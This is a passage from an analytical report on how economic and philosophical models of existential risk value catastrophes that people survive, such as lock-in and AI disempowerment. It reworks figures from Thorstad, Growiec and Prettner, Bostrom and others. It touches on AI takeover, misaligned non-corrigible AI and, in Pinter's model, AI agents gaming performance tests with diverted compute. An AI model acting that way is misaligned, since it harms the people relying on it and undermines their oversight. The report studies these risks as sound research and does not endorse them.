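Thorstad uses the model to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Preventing a catastrophe this century saves the century itself and everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers the probability of catastrophe by f × r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1.

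*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) models all existential catastrophes as extinction, though Thorstad acknowledges that people could survive some of them. He gives three reasons. First, many of the estimates he criticises do the same, and he doesn't want to be accused of fiddling with their assumptions. Second, including survivable catastrophes would make the models much more complicated. Third, he says that on many views, whatever value follows a survivable catastrophe "may be comparatively small". He invites readers who disagree to treat his conclusions as being about extinction only.

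*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses that narrower reading. It replaces centuries with years and allows risk and value to change over time, but still assigns zero value to the future after any catastrophe. Muñoz Morán explains in a footnote that relaxing this assumption would change the approach completely. Muñoz Morán is explicit that the model covers only extinction, and calls the usual label "existential" a misnomer for it. The model does include a quality weight before the catastrophe, since one year of value represents roughly 8 billion people at 0.85 QALYs each.

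### Adding a lock-in that lasts

The claim that little value remains is easy to test by replacing the zero with a locked-in state. Suppose a century of lock-in is worth (1 − s)v, where *s* is the severity weight, and suppose the lock-in has its own probability *e* of ending in extinction each century. It then lasts 1/e centuries on average, counting the one in which it begins, so its expected value on entry is

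(1 − s)v/e

If v = 1, r = 0.2, s = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the free era is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the locked-in era is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10. The locked-in era is worth more because it lasts a hundred centuries on average, even though each is only a tenth as good as a free century.

| Severity of the lock-in | e = 20% per century | e = 1% per century | e = 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 500 |
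| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two eras are equally valuable when e = (1 − s) × r/(1 − r), which is 2.5 percent per century at a severity of 0.9. Below that, the lock-in is worth more than the free future it replaced. (If severity is above 1, the entries turn negative and a longer lock-in is worse, a case for a later section.)

No one knows whether a lock-in would be safer than freedom. The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* eliminated the danger from bioweapons, and a regime that watches everyone might well do something similar. But a single regime can make a single fatal mistake, and an AI in charge might no longer have any reason to keep humans alive. If the lock-in is exactly as dangerous as the free era, the residual is half a century of value, which Thorstad fairly describes as small.

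His description is also fair if the free future is long. He discusses the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level. If risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.1 percent in every century after that, the free future is worth about 641 centuries, and a residual of 10 is less than 2 percent of that. Thorstad's reason for ignoring the residual is therefore strongest under this hypothesis, which he thinks is poorly supported. If risk instead stays at 20 percent, the free future is worth four centuries, and the residual under a dictatorship could easily be larger.

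### When the zero is harmless

None of this changes the answer to Thorstad's question. Suppose every catastrophe is a lock-in worth 10. At a constant risk of 20 percent, humanity is certain to end up in one eventually, and the model doesn't discount, so the whole future is worth 4 + 10 = 14. Preventing a lock-in this century gains the century (1) and the future after it (14) but gives up the value of the lock-in (10), for a net gain of 1 + 14 − 10 = 5. The Simple Model, which values catastrophe at zero, also gives 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is still worth f × v, because it only postpones a lock-in that is worth the same whenever it starts.

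*High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's 2022 paper, predicts roughly this in a footnote. It says that distinguishing extinction from other catastrophes may have interesting consequences, but will not make risk reduction more important. That prediction is correct in the case just described.

The Simple Model stops being right when catastrophes come in two kinds and an action affects only one of them. If half of all catastrophes are extinctions and the other half are lock-ins worth 10, the future is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Preventing an extinction this century saves 1 + 9 = 10. Preventing a lock-in saves 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, since the free world and the locked-in one have the same expected value. The Simple Model puts both at 5. The exact tie between the two worlds depends on these numbers, but preventing an extinction is still worth more when they change. With e at 2 percent, it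 is worth 7.5 and preventing a lock-in is worth 2.5. Readers who find it absurd that a permanent dictatorship could be no loss may want to reject the severity of 0.9, the 1 percent risk or the practice of adding up welfare over centuries, but the Simple Model doesn't show which of these they are rejecting.

The residual can also change a policy conclusion. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost per life-year saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. In their estimate, the spending reduces the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 percent. Thorstad objects that they ignore every other risk, although someone saved from a pandemic may be killed by something else in the next century. If total risk is 20 percent per century and the spending reduces risk only in this century, the most favourable of their three models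 gives $250 to $1,000 per life-year, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

Those figures assume that all the other catastrophes are extinctions too. If they are instead lock-ins with a residual of 10, people who escape the pandemic can expect much more future welfare. The cost then falls to between $89 and $339 per life-year, counting a year under lock-in as a tenth of a normal year. At the low end of that range, biosecurity is more cost-effective than the charities.

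### Disempowerment as a probability of death

Economists who study AI have a more elaborate version of the same shortcut. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper revised in April 2026, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. The growth comes from transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. Their formula for the probability of doom is

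p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, and p₄ that an AI that starts with good goals is "non-corrigible", meaning nobody can correct those goals when they turn out to be wrong. If all four are 0.5, the probability of the first path to doom is 0.125 and that of the second is 0.0625, which total about 19 percent.

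Growiec and Prettner define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". Yet they expect any AI takeover to be irreversible, even in their best outcome, "cornucopia", in which a well-meaning AI runs a booming economy for humanity's benefit. Humans in cornucopia have lost control for good, so they are permanently disempowered by the definition in Sienicki and Sienicki. Growiec and Prettner's model therefore gives permanent disempowerment a severity of 0 when the AI is well-meaning and 1 when it isn't.

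The severity of 1 comes from the way they add up welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

C(t) is human consumption in year *t*, *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. The utility function is the CRRA formula from Martin and Pindyck's model with a constant added:

u(C) = [C^(1−θ) − 1] / (1 − θ)

Growiec and Prettner call the curvature θ instead of η. They measure consumption, C, in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, so C is never below 1 and utility is never below 0. The dead also have a utility of 0, so no life in the model can be worse than being dead.

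A bad takeover can reduce welfare in this integral only by lowering M(t). Growiec and Prettner also describe subtler harms, including the loss of agency and purpose, broken social ties, and suffering from "living in a dystopian world under TAI rule" ("TAI" is transformative AI). But in their calculations, they include these harms in a yearly probability of extinction that rises with consumption. People living in the dystopia therefore get the full utility of their consumption until extinction.

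### How much risk the planner accepts

The results depend heavily on θ. The table assumes that the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year and that AI would raise annual growth from 1.75 to 30 percent.

| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
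| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which they say most empirical estimates support, and use 1.5 for their headline results. (In one passage they give the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent, which contradicts their table.) They conclude that society should not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

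The sharp change between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 appears because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 2, the formula becomes u = 1 − 1/C, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A planner whose people are already close to the ceiling can add very little to their utility through growth, but would lose all of it in an extinction.

How close people today are to the highest possible utility depends on the consumption level at which utility is set to zero. Growiec and Prettner start from today's consumption without saying what multiple of subsistence it is, but their results imply about 47,000. That looks like a year's consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. At θ = 2, people today would then have 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility.

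Martin and Pindyck's *k*, the value of a life as a multiple of lifetime consumption, can be used to check this. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, the same multiple is u(C)/[C × u′(C)], which equals C − 1 at θ = 2. If C starts at 47,000, a life is worth about 47,000 times what the person consumes. The multiple is about 430 at θ = 1.5, and it comes near the usual range of 3 to 10 only at θ = 1, where it is 11.

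### A takeover that people survive

The model can value a partial loss, although Growiec and Prettner never use it that way. With θ = 2, a population living at ten times subsistence has a utility of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A takeover that kills nobody but permanently halves consumption leaves them at five times subsistence, with a utility of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. That is a loss of 0.1 out of 0.9, so the severity is 11 percent. If the takeover counts as doom, the severity in the model is 100 percent.

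If consumption starts at eight times subsistence, where *k* is 7, halving it has a severity of 14 percent, as in Martin and Pindyck's model. If it starts at 47,000 times subsistence, the severity is 0.002 percent, so treating this impoverishment as extinction overstates the loss by a factor of about 47,000.

The planner's decision changes accordingly. Let A be total discounted welfare in cornucopia, B welfare without transformative AI, and H welfare on the no-AI path with consumption permanently halved. The planner is indifferent when the probability of the bad takeover is

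p = (A − B)/(A − H)

For extinction, H is replaced by 0.

| θ | Acceptable chance of extinction, as published | The same with k set to 7 | Acceptable chance of a takeover that halves consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7% | 46% |

Two results in this table seem more important than the headline ones. Setting the value of life at an ordinary level raises the acceptable risk of extinction at θ = 1.5 from about 1 in 360 to about 1 in 7, so the finding that AI must be "almost" completely safe depends heavily on a subsistence level of a dollar a year. A planner who would accept no more than a 0.28 percent chance of extinction would also accept a 65 percent chance of a takeover that halves everyone's consumption. The last column doesn't depend on the zero level, because nobody dies in that scenario.

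This model counts only consumption, as Martin and Pindyck's does, so it doesn't justify accepting a 65 percent chance of disempowerment. A planner who also cared about freedom would accept a lower probability. If life under the AI had a severity of 0.3 compared with a future without transformative AI, the acceptable probability at θ = 1.5 would be about 35 percent with *k* at 7, or 0.9 percent with the published starting point. A p(doom) figure that mixes extinction with disempowerment, like the one from the AI Impacts survey, can't be compared with any of these thresholds.

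### How much the planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would permanently give up to remove the risk from a future with transformative AI. They report these figures only for θ = 1 because, they argue, a planner with a higher θ would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly all consumption to remove the risk.

| Threat removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
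|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years if humanity survives the takeover | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of each | 25% |

Payments this large are less strange than they look because they come out of economic growth of 30 percent a year, which happens only if the AI works. At that rate, someone who gives up 87.5 percent of consumption is back at today's standard of living in about seven years.

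With log utility (θ = 1), paying a constant share of consumption lowers utility by the same amount every year, so the effect of a severity weight is easy to calculate. Removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 2.08 units of utility a year, so the planner would pay up to 87.5 percent of consumption and keep e^(−2.08) = 12.5 percent. If the threat were a lock-in that destroyed 30 percent of the welfare in cornucopia (a severity of 0.3), the benefit would be 0.3 × 2.08 = 0.62 units, and the planner would pay 46 percent and keep 54. At a severity of 0.1, the payment is 19 percent. The payment falls more slowly than the severity, so multiplying 87.5 percent by 0.3 would understate it at 26 percent.

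Even 19 percent of consumption is far more than the world spends on AI safety, which Growiec and Prettner put at close to zero percent of world output. Their conclusion that society spends too little therefore holds even with a much lower severity weight, provided that more spending would reduce the risk, but their conclusion about when to build the technology is much more sensitive to that weight.

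### Defining the problem away

Other economists avoid the difficulty by defining existential risk narrowly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines it as the risk of human extinction or "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". A severity of 1 is then correct by definition, but the definition excludes most of what people mean by disempowerment. A permanent dictatorship that leaves people with a tenth of their welfare is not an existential catastrophe in this sense, so a reader can't use a probability from Ord or Carlsmith in the model.

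Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress may lower the total risk humanity faces, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so existential risk could rise for a time and then fall. This main result also depends on catastrophes killing people rather than only making them poorer. They contrast this with Martin and Pindyck, whose catastrophes amount to proportional cuts in consumption. People would give up the same share of their income to avoid losing half of it whether they are rich or poor, so growth by itself gives them no reason to spend a larger share on safety.

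Two lock-ins that look equally bad today can have opposite implications for whether a richer world would protect itself. If a lock-in takes a fixed fraction of people's welfare, the argument still works, with everything scaled down by the severity weight. If it takes a fixed fraction of their consumption, the extra willingness to pay for safety disappears, and so does this reason for expecting the risk to fall.

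### A model with a partial loss

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, written at the Bank for International Settlements and dated November 2026, has a catastrophe that people survive with part of their income. Firms in the model hand computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it from productive work to a task their owners never authorised, such as gaming a performance test. The more they divert, the higher the probability *q* of a common loss, after which every worker and owner keeps only a fraction *ρ* of their income. (This *ρ* has nothing to do with the discount rate above.)

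Households have log utility, so if income before the loss is Y, their expected utility once production has taken place is

log Y + q × log ρ

Pinter's model takes the severity of the catastrophe as an explicit input, ρ, where lower values are more severe. One example uses ρ = 0.5 and another uses ρ = 0.01. Each percentage point of catastrophe probability lowers utility by 0.0069 units in the first and by 0.046 in the second, or 6.6 times as much. This loss is part of the reason firms in Pinter's one-sector economy can install more AI than is good for society, because each firm ignores the effect of its own investment on everyone's risk.

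Pinter's model doesn't represent lock-in, though. In the basic version the loss occurs at a single date, and in an extension with many periods the economy gradually rebuilds its AI capacity. The model also has the opposite limitation to Growiec and Prettner's. Because log ρ falls without limit as ρ approaches zero, the model can value the loss of 99 percent of income but not the loss of all of it.

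To turn these losses into severity weights, a modeller has to choose a zero level, and the weights again depend on that choice. With Growiec and Prettner's starting point of 47,000 times subsistence, permanently losing half of one's income has a severity of 0.06 and losing 99 percent has a severity of 0.43. With *k* set to 7, the weights are 0.10 and 0.66.

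## Bostrom's timing model: risk of death, share killed and quality of life

Growiec and Prettner concluded that society should not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) even if it were very likely to kill them all. Both models treat failure as death, but success gives Growiec and Prettner's planner extra consumption, which soon adds little utility, while it gives the people in Bostrom's model more than a thousand years of life.

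Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so only people who already exist count. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

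### The go/no-go result

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. If the yearly death rate *m* never changes, life expectancy is 1/*m*, here about 1,400 years.

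Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Life expectancy at the decision to launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 years expected without launching if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, people can expect 42 years on average, because they have a 97 percent chance of dying at once and a 3 percent chance of a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

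The general version includes quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). q₀ and q₁ are the quality weights for a year of life before and after, as in a QALY calculation. A life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ QALYs and a life after a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, and rearranging this gives the formula.

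| Quality of life after launch | Highest risk, if people then live 1,400 years | Highest risk, if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life matters a lot in the last column, where superintelligence adds only 20 years, but little in the middle column, because the extra years there are already worth so much.

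### Waiting for a safer launch

A launch might become safer if researchers have more time. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so that the risk after *t* years is P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt). Life expectancy with a launch at *t* is then

E(t) = [1 − e^(−m₀t)] / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × [1 − P(t)] / m₁

The first term is the number of years people expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the share still alive at *t* by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

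P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk reaches P*, 32 percent. Life expectancy is then 774 years. Waiting longer would lose more years of life to deaths during the wait than the extra safety would save.

In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is under ten years, and often it is zero. (One entry in the table of delays looks wrong. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.) He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

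### Footnote 21

Bostrom uses P(doom) for the probability that AI causes human extinction. In footnote 21, he adds that it could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. A 50 percent chance of killing 40 percent of people would then count as a P(doom) of 20 percent, and average life expectancy would be 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years.

In this report's terms, the footnote replaces a risk of death that everyone faces with the share of the population killed. It does not account for how the survivors live. If an AI permanently took control of the world without killing anyone, the share killed would be 0, and the formula would count 1,400 good years for everyone. Disempowerment would therefore have a severity of 0, compared with 1 in Thorstad's models.

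The same gap affects Bostrom's stronger claim that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence is plausibly as high as 100 percent, because such an AI might not kill everyone. Suppose the AI is certain to be misaligned and to kill 90 percent of people. If the survivors live for 1,400 years, the average is 140 years, which is still better than the ordinary 40. But if the AI doesn't give them the new medicine, they live only 40 years and the average is 4. The claim therefore depends on a misaligned AI keeping its survivors young for centuries, in lives of normal quality. This may happen, but it is a much stronger assumption than that some people survive.

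### Killing everyone with some probability, or some people for certain

A commenter on the forum version argued that footnote 21 undermines much of the paper. The objection compares a universal gamble, in which a launch has a probability R of killing everyone, with a certain killing, in which it kills a randomly chosen share R of people. Everyone left alive gets the longer life in both cases. With 8 billion people and R at 97 percent, the two look like this:

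| | Universal gamble | Certain killing |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 97% chance of 8 billion | 7.76 billion |
| Survivors | 3% chance of 8 billion | 240 million |
| Expected person-years for existing people | 336 billion | 336 billion |

Without a launch, the 8 billion people would live a total of 320 billion person-years, so the go/no-go model ranks both options above doing nothing. The commenter expects almost everyone to find the certain killing horrible. To the commenter, the universal gamble seems even worse because it will probably leave no future generations, so the commenter concludes that anyone who rejects the certain killing should also reject the gamble. The commenter also says the more complicated models have the same problem at lower values of R, such as the 32 percent in the example above.

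Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, which is why he added other models. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes scored the same. The results of random selection are radically unequal even though everyone has the same chance.

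His description of the simple model is right, but the added models don't distinguish the gamble from the killing. They apply diminishing utility to each person's own lifetime, and each person faces the same odds in both cases. Giving extra weight to people with short or bad lives doesn't change this, as long as each person's weight depends only on their own life. The gamble and the killing are equally good on any view that counts only existing people, adds up a value for each of them and weights the total by probability.

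Concern for inequality between people breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, because everyone then shares the same fate. Concern for future generations can favour the certain killing instead. If the future would otherwise contain *F* person-years, the gamble preserves 0.03 × *F* in expectation. The certain killing preserves nearly all of *F* if the 240 million survivors rebuild their numbers, but only 0.03 × *F* if the population stays 97 percent smaller permanently, which is possible in some of Alexandrie and Eden's models. In that case the two options are equal on the total view as well. The commenter's claim that the gamble is worse therefore holds only if the population recovers at least partly.

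In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper considers people's well-being but largely ignores their other preferences, such as Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. If those preferences count, even a view limited to existing people could treat extinction as worse than an equal number of expected deaths. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. QALY totals don't measure consent, so two launches with the same expected welfare could still differ in whether they are acceptable.

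A little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait before launch. The commenter who objected to footnote 21 also proposed a test in which people accept a life expectancy 10 percent below the maximum to protect those generations. In the example with a starting risk of 50 percent, they could then wait nearly 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which presents an earlier timing model, similarly suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

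### Survivors who have lost control

In the simple model, a launch leads either to universal death or to a much longer life. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum post about the paper, lists outcomes worse than extinction among the model's biggest omissions, and suggests that many people could imagine such an outcome as the permanent victory of their political enemies. Another commenter thought that inescapable servitude was likely if powerful people made AI obey them alone. Someone replied that servants have no economic use once machines do everything better, but conceded that this would not prevent cruelty.

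Adding disempowered survivors requires only a quality weight and a lifespan. Take a normal year today as 1:

| Life after the launch | Years | Quality | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Disempowered, with the new medicine | 1,400 | 0.5 | 700 |
| Disempowered, with the new medicine | 1,400 | 0.029 | 40 |
| Disempowered, with the new medicine | 1,400 | −0.1 | −140 |
| Disempowered, without the new medicine | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

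At half of normal quality, permanent disempowerment counts as a gain of 660 QALYs per person. It becomes a loss only if quality falls below about 0.03, where a year is worth about ten normal days. I doubt that many people would consider such a bleak life after a takeover an even trade for their present one. Readers who agree have a reason to reject either the assumption that value rises linearly with extra years or the idea that QALYs can measure what people lose when they lose their freedom.

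If quality of life is below zero, living longer makes the total worse. At a quality of −0.1, 1,400 years of life total −140, while the 40 years a person would live without the new medicine total −4. Dying at the launch scores 0, so the person would be better off dying then. The health surveys discussed earlier provide no quality weight for this kind of life, and a small error around zero becomes very large when multiplied by 1,400.

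Bostrom's formulas can include a severity weight, *s*, the fraction of the value of a successful launch that people lose if the launch fails. Death has a severity of 1, and survival at half quality has a severity of 0.5. Replacing P(t) with s × P(t) in the timing formula divides the risk at which it is best to launch by *s*. The highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model also changes, from 0.971 to 0.971/s. The table applies this to the example with a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, and assumes that quality of life after a successful launch is the same as today.

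| What failure means for everyone | Severity | Highest risk, now or never | Best risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years at quality 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | 50% (already below the 64% threshold) | None |
| Immediate death | 1 | 97% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 1,400 years at quality −0.1 | 1.1 | 88% | 29% | 10.7 years |
| 1,400 years at quality −0.567 | 1.567 | 62% | 20% | 17.6 years |

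The last row uses the worst health state in the UK value set. Even for that state, the go/no-go model would allow a 62 percent chance of living in it for 1,400 years in return for a 38 percent chance of 1,400 normal years. The threshold is so high because the model adds centuries of good life and centuries of misery on the same linear scale.

With linear QALYs, a severity weight and a share of the population killed are still equivalent if nobody's life is worse than death. Halving everyone's quality of life for 1,400 years leaves an average of 700 QALYs, and so does killing half the people and letting the rest live 1,400 years at normal quality. But no share killed is equivalent to a quality of −0.1, because a takeover would have to kill 110 percent of the population to match it.

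### Diminishing utility and discounting

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as Bostrom acknowledges. He therefore applies CRRA utility, the formula Martin and Pindyck used for consumption, to a person's total QALYs:

u(X) = X^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

*X* is the number of QALYs, and γ (gamma) sets how fast extra ones lose value. Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Because γ is below 1, zero QALYs has a utility of 0, so death isn't infinitely bad.

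Without discounting, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of universal death from 97.1 to 92.8 percent. It also makes the two conventions give different results. A guaranteed 700 QALYs has 60 percent of the utility of 1,400, because 0.5^0.74 is about 0.60. Halving everyone's quality of life now has a severity of 0.40, so it is as bad as killing 40 percent of people rather than half.

Diminishing marginal utility makes people more cautious about gambling for a long disempowered life, but the break-even quality stays at 0.03 because a guaranteed gain in QALYs still increases utility.

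This formula also cannot value a life worse than death, because a negative number raised to the power 0.74 has no real value. Bostrom also tests an exponential function, u(X) = [1 − e^(−κX)]/κ, with κ (kappa) at 0.004. This function works for negative totals, although he never applies it to any. It gives −140 QALYs a utility of −188 and +140 QALYs a utility of +107, so misery counts for more than an equal amount of good life.

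Discounting changes the result for disempowered survivors much more. If people discount future years at a rate *ρ*, a life of constant quality *q* is worth q/(m + ρ) QALYs today. Bostrom uses rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent, which give these values:

| Yearly discount rate | Normal life without a launch | 1,400 years at quality 0.5 | 1,400 years at quality −0.1 | Break-even quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
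| 0% | 40 | 700 | −140 | 0.03 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 31.8 | −6.4 | 0.39 |
| 3% | 18.2 | 16.3 | −3.3 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 9.9 | −2.0 | 0.68 |

At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 percent, disempowerment at half quality of life goes from a gain of 660 QALYs to a loss of about 2. That seems closer to how people would judge it, but the reason is unsatisfying. Discounting gives later centuries almost no weight, whether they are good or bad, so it also shrinks a total of −140 QALYs to −3.3. Someone who would have to live through those centuries might disagree with that weighting.

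### Dictatorship as a side effect of a pause

None of the paper's appendices adds an outcome in which people survive a failed launch but are worse off. The models allow for safety tests, changing death rates and different speeds of progress, but if a launch fails, they count only the QALYs people had before it. The paper assumes that both quality weights are positive.

Bostrom discusses bad outcomes that people survive, but as possible effects of trying to stop or delay AI. Enforcing a pause might require a strong system of control and make a totalitarian future more likely. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military and raise the risk of a coup. A tightly enforced international ban could become permanent or eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. These dangers are plausible, but he gives them no probabilities or quality weights and leaves them out of his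 delay calculations.

A launch could also put one group or one AI permanently in charge, so a fair comparison would include dictatorship on both sides. Even then, the QALY total would be higher under the dictatorship with better medicine. If a pause led to a regime that halved everyone's quality of life for their remaining 40 years, the model would count a loss of 20 QALYs per person. If a launch led to an equally oppressive regime that kept people alive for 1,400 years, the undiscounted model would count a gain of 660 QALYs per person.

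## Loss measured against the best future available

Bostrom's model can count an oppressive regime with good medicine as a gain because it compares the regime with life today. Other philosophers compare a locked-in world with the best future humanity could have had. By that standard, both the same regime and a permanent society in which everyone is happy may be almost as bad as extinction.

This third convention sets extinction at 0 and the best attainable future at 1. The severity of any other outcome is the fraction of attainable value that it forgoes:

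s = 1 − (value of the outcome / value of the best attainable future)

A future that achieves a tenth of the value that was possible has a severity of 0.9, however content its inhabitants are. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that conserves humans like giant pandas. Those humans might live well, but the severity would still be close to 1.

### Loss after the fact and loss in expectation

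Greaves examines two ways to define existential catastrophe by lost value. The first considers what actually happens and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as the amount that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Because this amount is a difference between two outcomes, people can talk about fractions of it without agreeing on an absolute zero for value.

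Under this definition, people who have just seen a totalitarian takeover can't be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime may yet fall. Trivial acts could also qualify. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and the delay changes who is later born and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is odd but perhaps harmless, since nobody could have predicted the result. Counting only the harm within the event itself would avoid the oddity but also exclude real takeovers, which do most of their harm later.

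The second definition uses expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate, painless extinction and α is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α but considers 50 percent reasonable too.

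Deciding what "if C" means is difficult. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only the inner circle knows this and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If the public found out, its estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. A definition that updates the probabilities on the news would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though the discovery made nothing worse. Greaves therefore prefers a definition based on what an event would cause, which counts the takeover because it caused the lock-in, but doesn't count the discovery.

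Catastrophes that have already happened raise a similar problem. Someone who has known since 2010 about a lock-in that year has already lowered their expectations, so by 2023 the event no longer reduces expected value. One solution Greaves offers is to use the probabilities from before the event. Modellers need the same rule, because a baseline estimated after a takeover would already reflect much of the loss.

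Ord's definition refers to humanity's "potential", which could mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this reading because it implies that a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of falling would destroy no potential, since the best possible future would be as good as before. She concludes that "potential" should mean expected value.

With expected value as the baseline, the size of a loss depends on how hopeful people had reason to be. Greaves describes in abstract terms a future that may go very well or much less well, where even the worse result is far better than extinction. Suppose the great future is worth 100, a pleasant but limited one is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0. If humanity locks itself into the pleasant future, the loss is:

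| Chance of the great future beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Share of expected value lost | Share of best future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 19 | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 10.9 | 8% | 90% |

With α at 50 percent, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe only in the first row. It is a 90 percent loss relative to the best future even in the last row, where the great future was unlikely.

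### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) measures the value of the future against the best feasible future and expresses its expected value as the product of two factors, S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe that leaves a future of roughly zero value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives this product by assuming that nearly all value lies in the far future and that present actions don't change the chance of surviving later centuries.

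In MacAskill's example, which he says is close to his own view, the probability of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future given survival (F) is 0.1, where the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing the best feasible future given survival would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

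The arithmetic is right, but the two gains don't add up to the full shortfall of 0.92. The remaining 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) comes only from solving both problems.

The ratio between the gains is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing:

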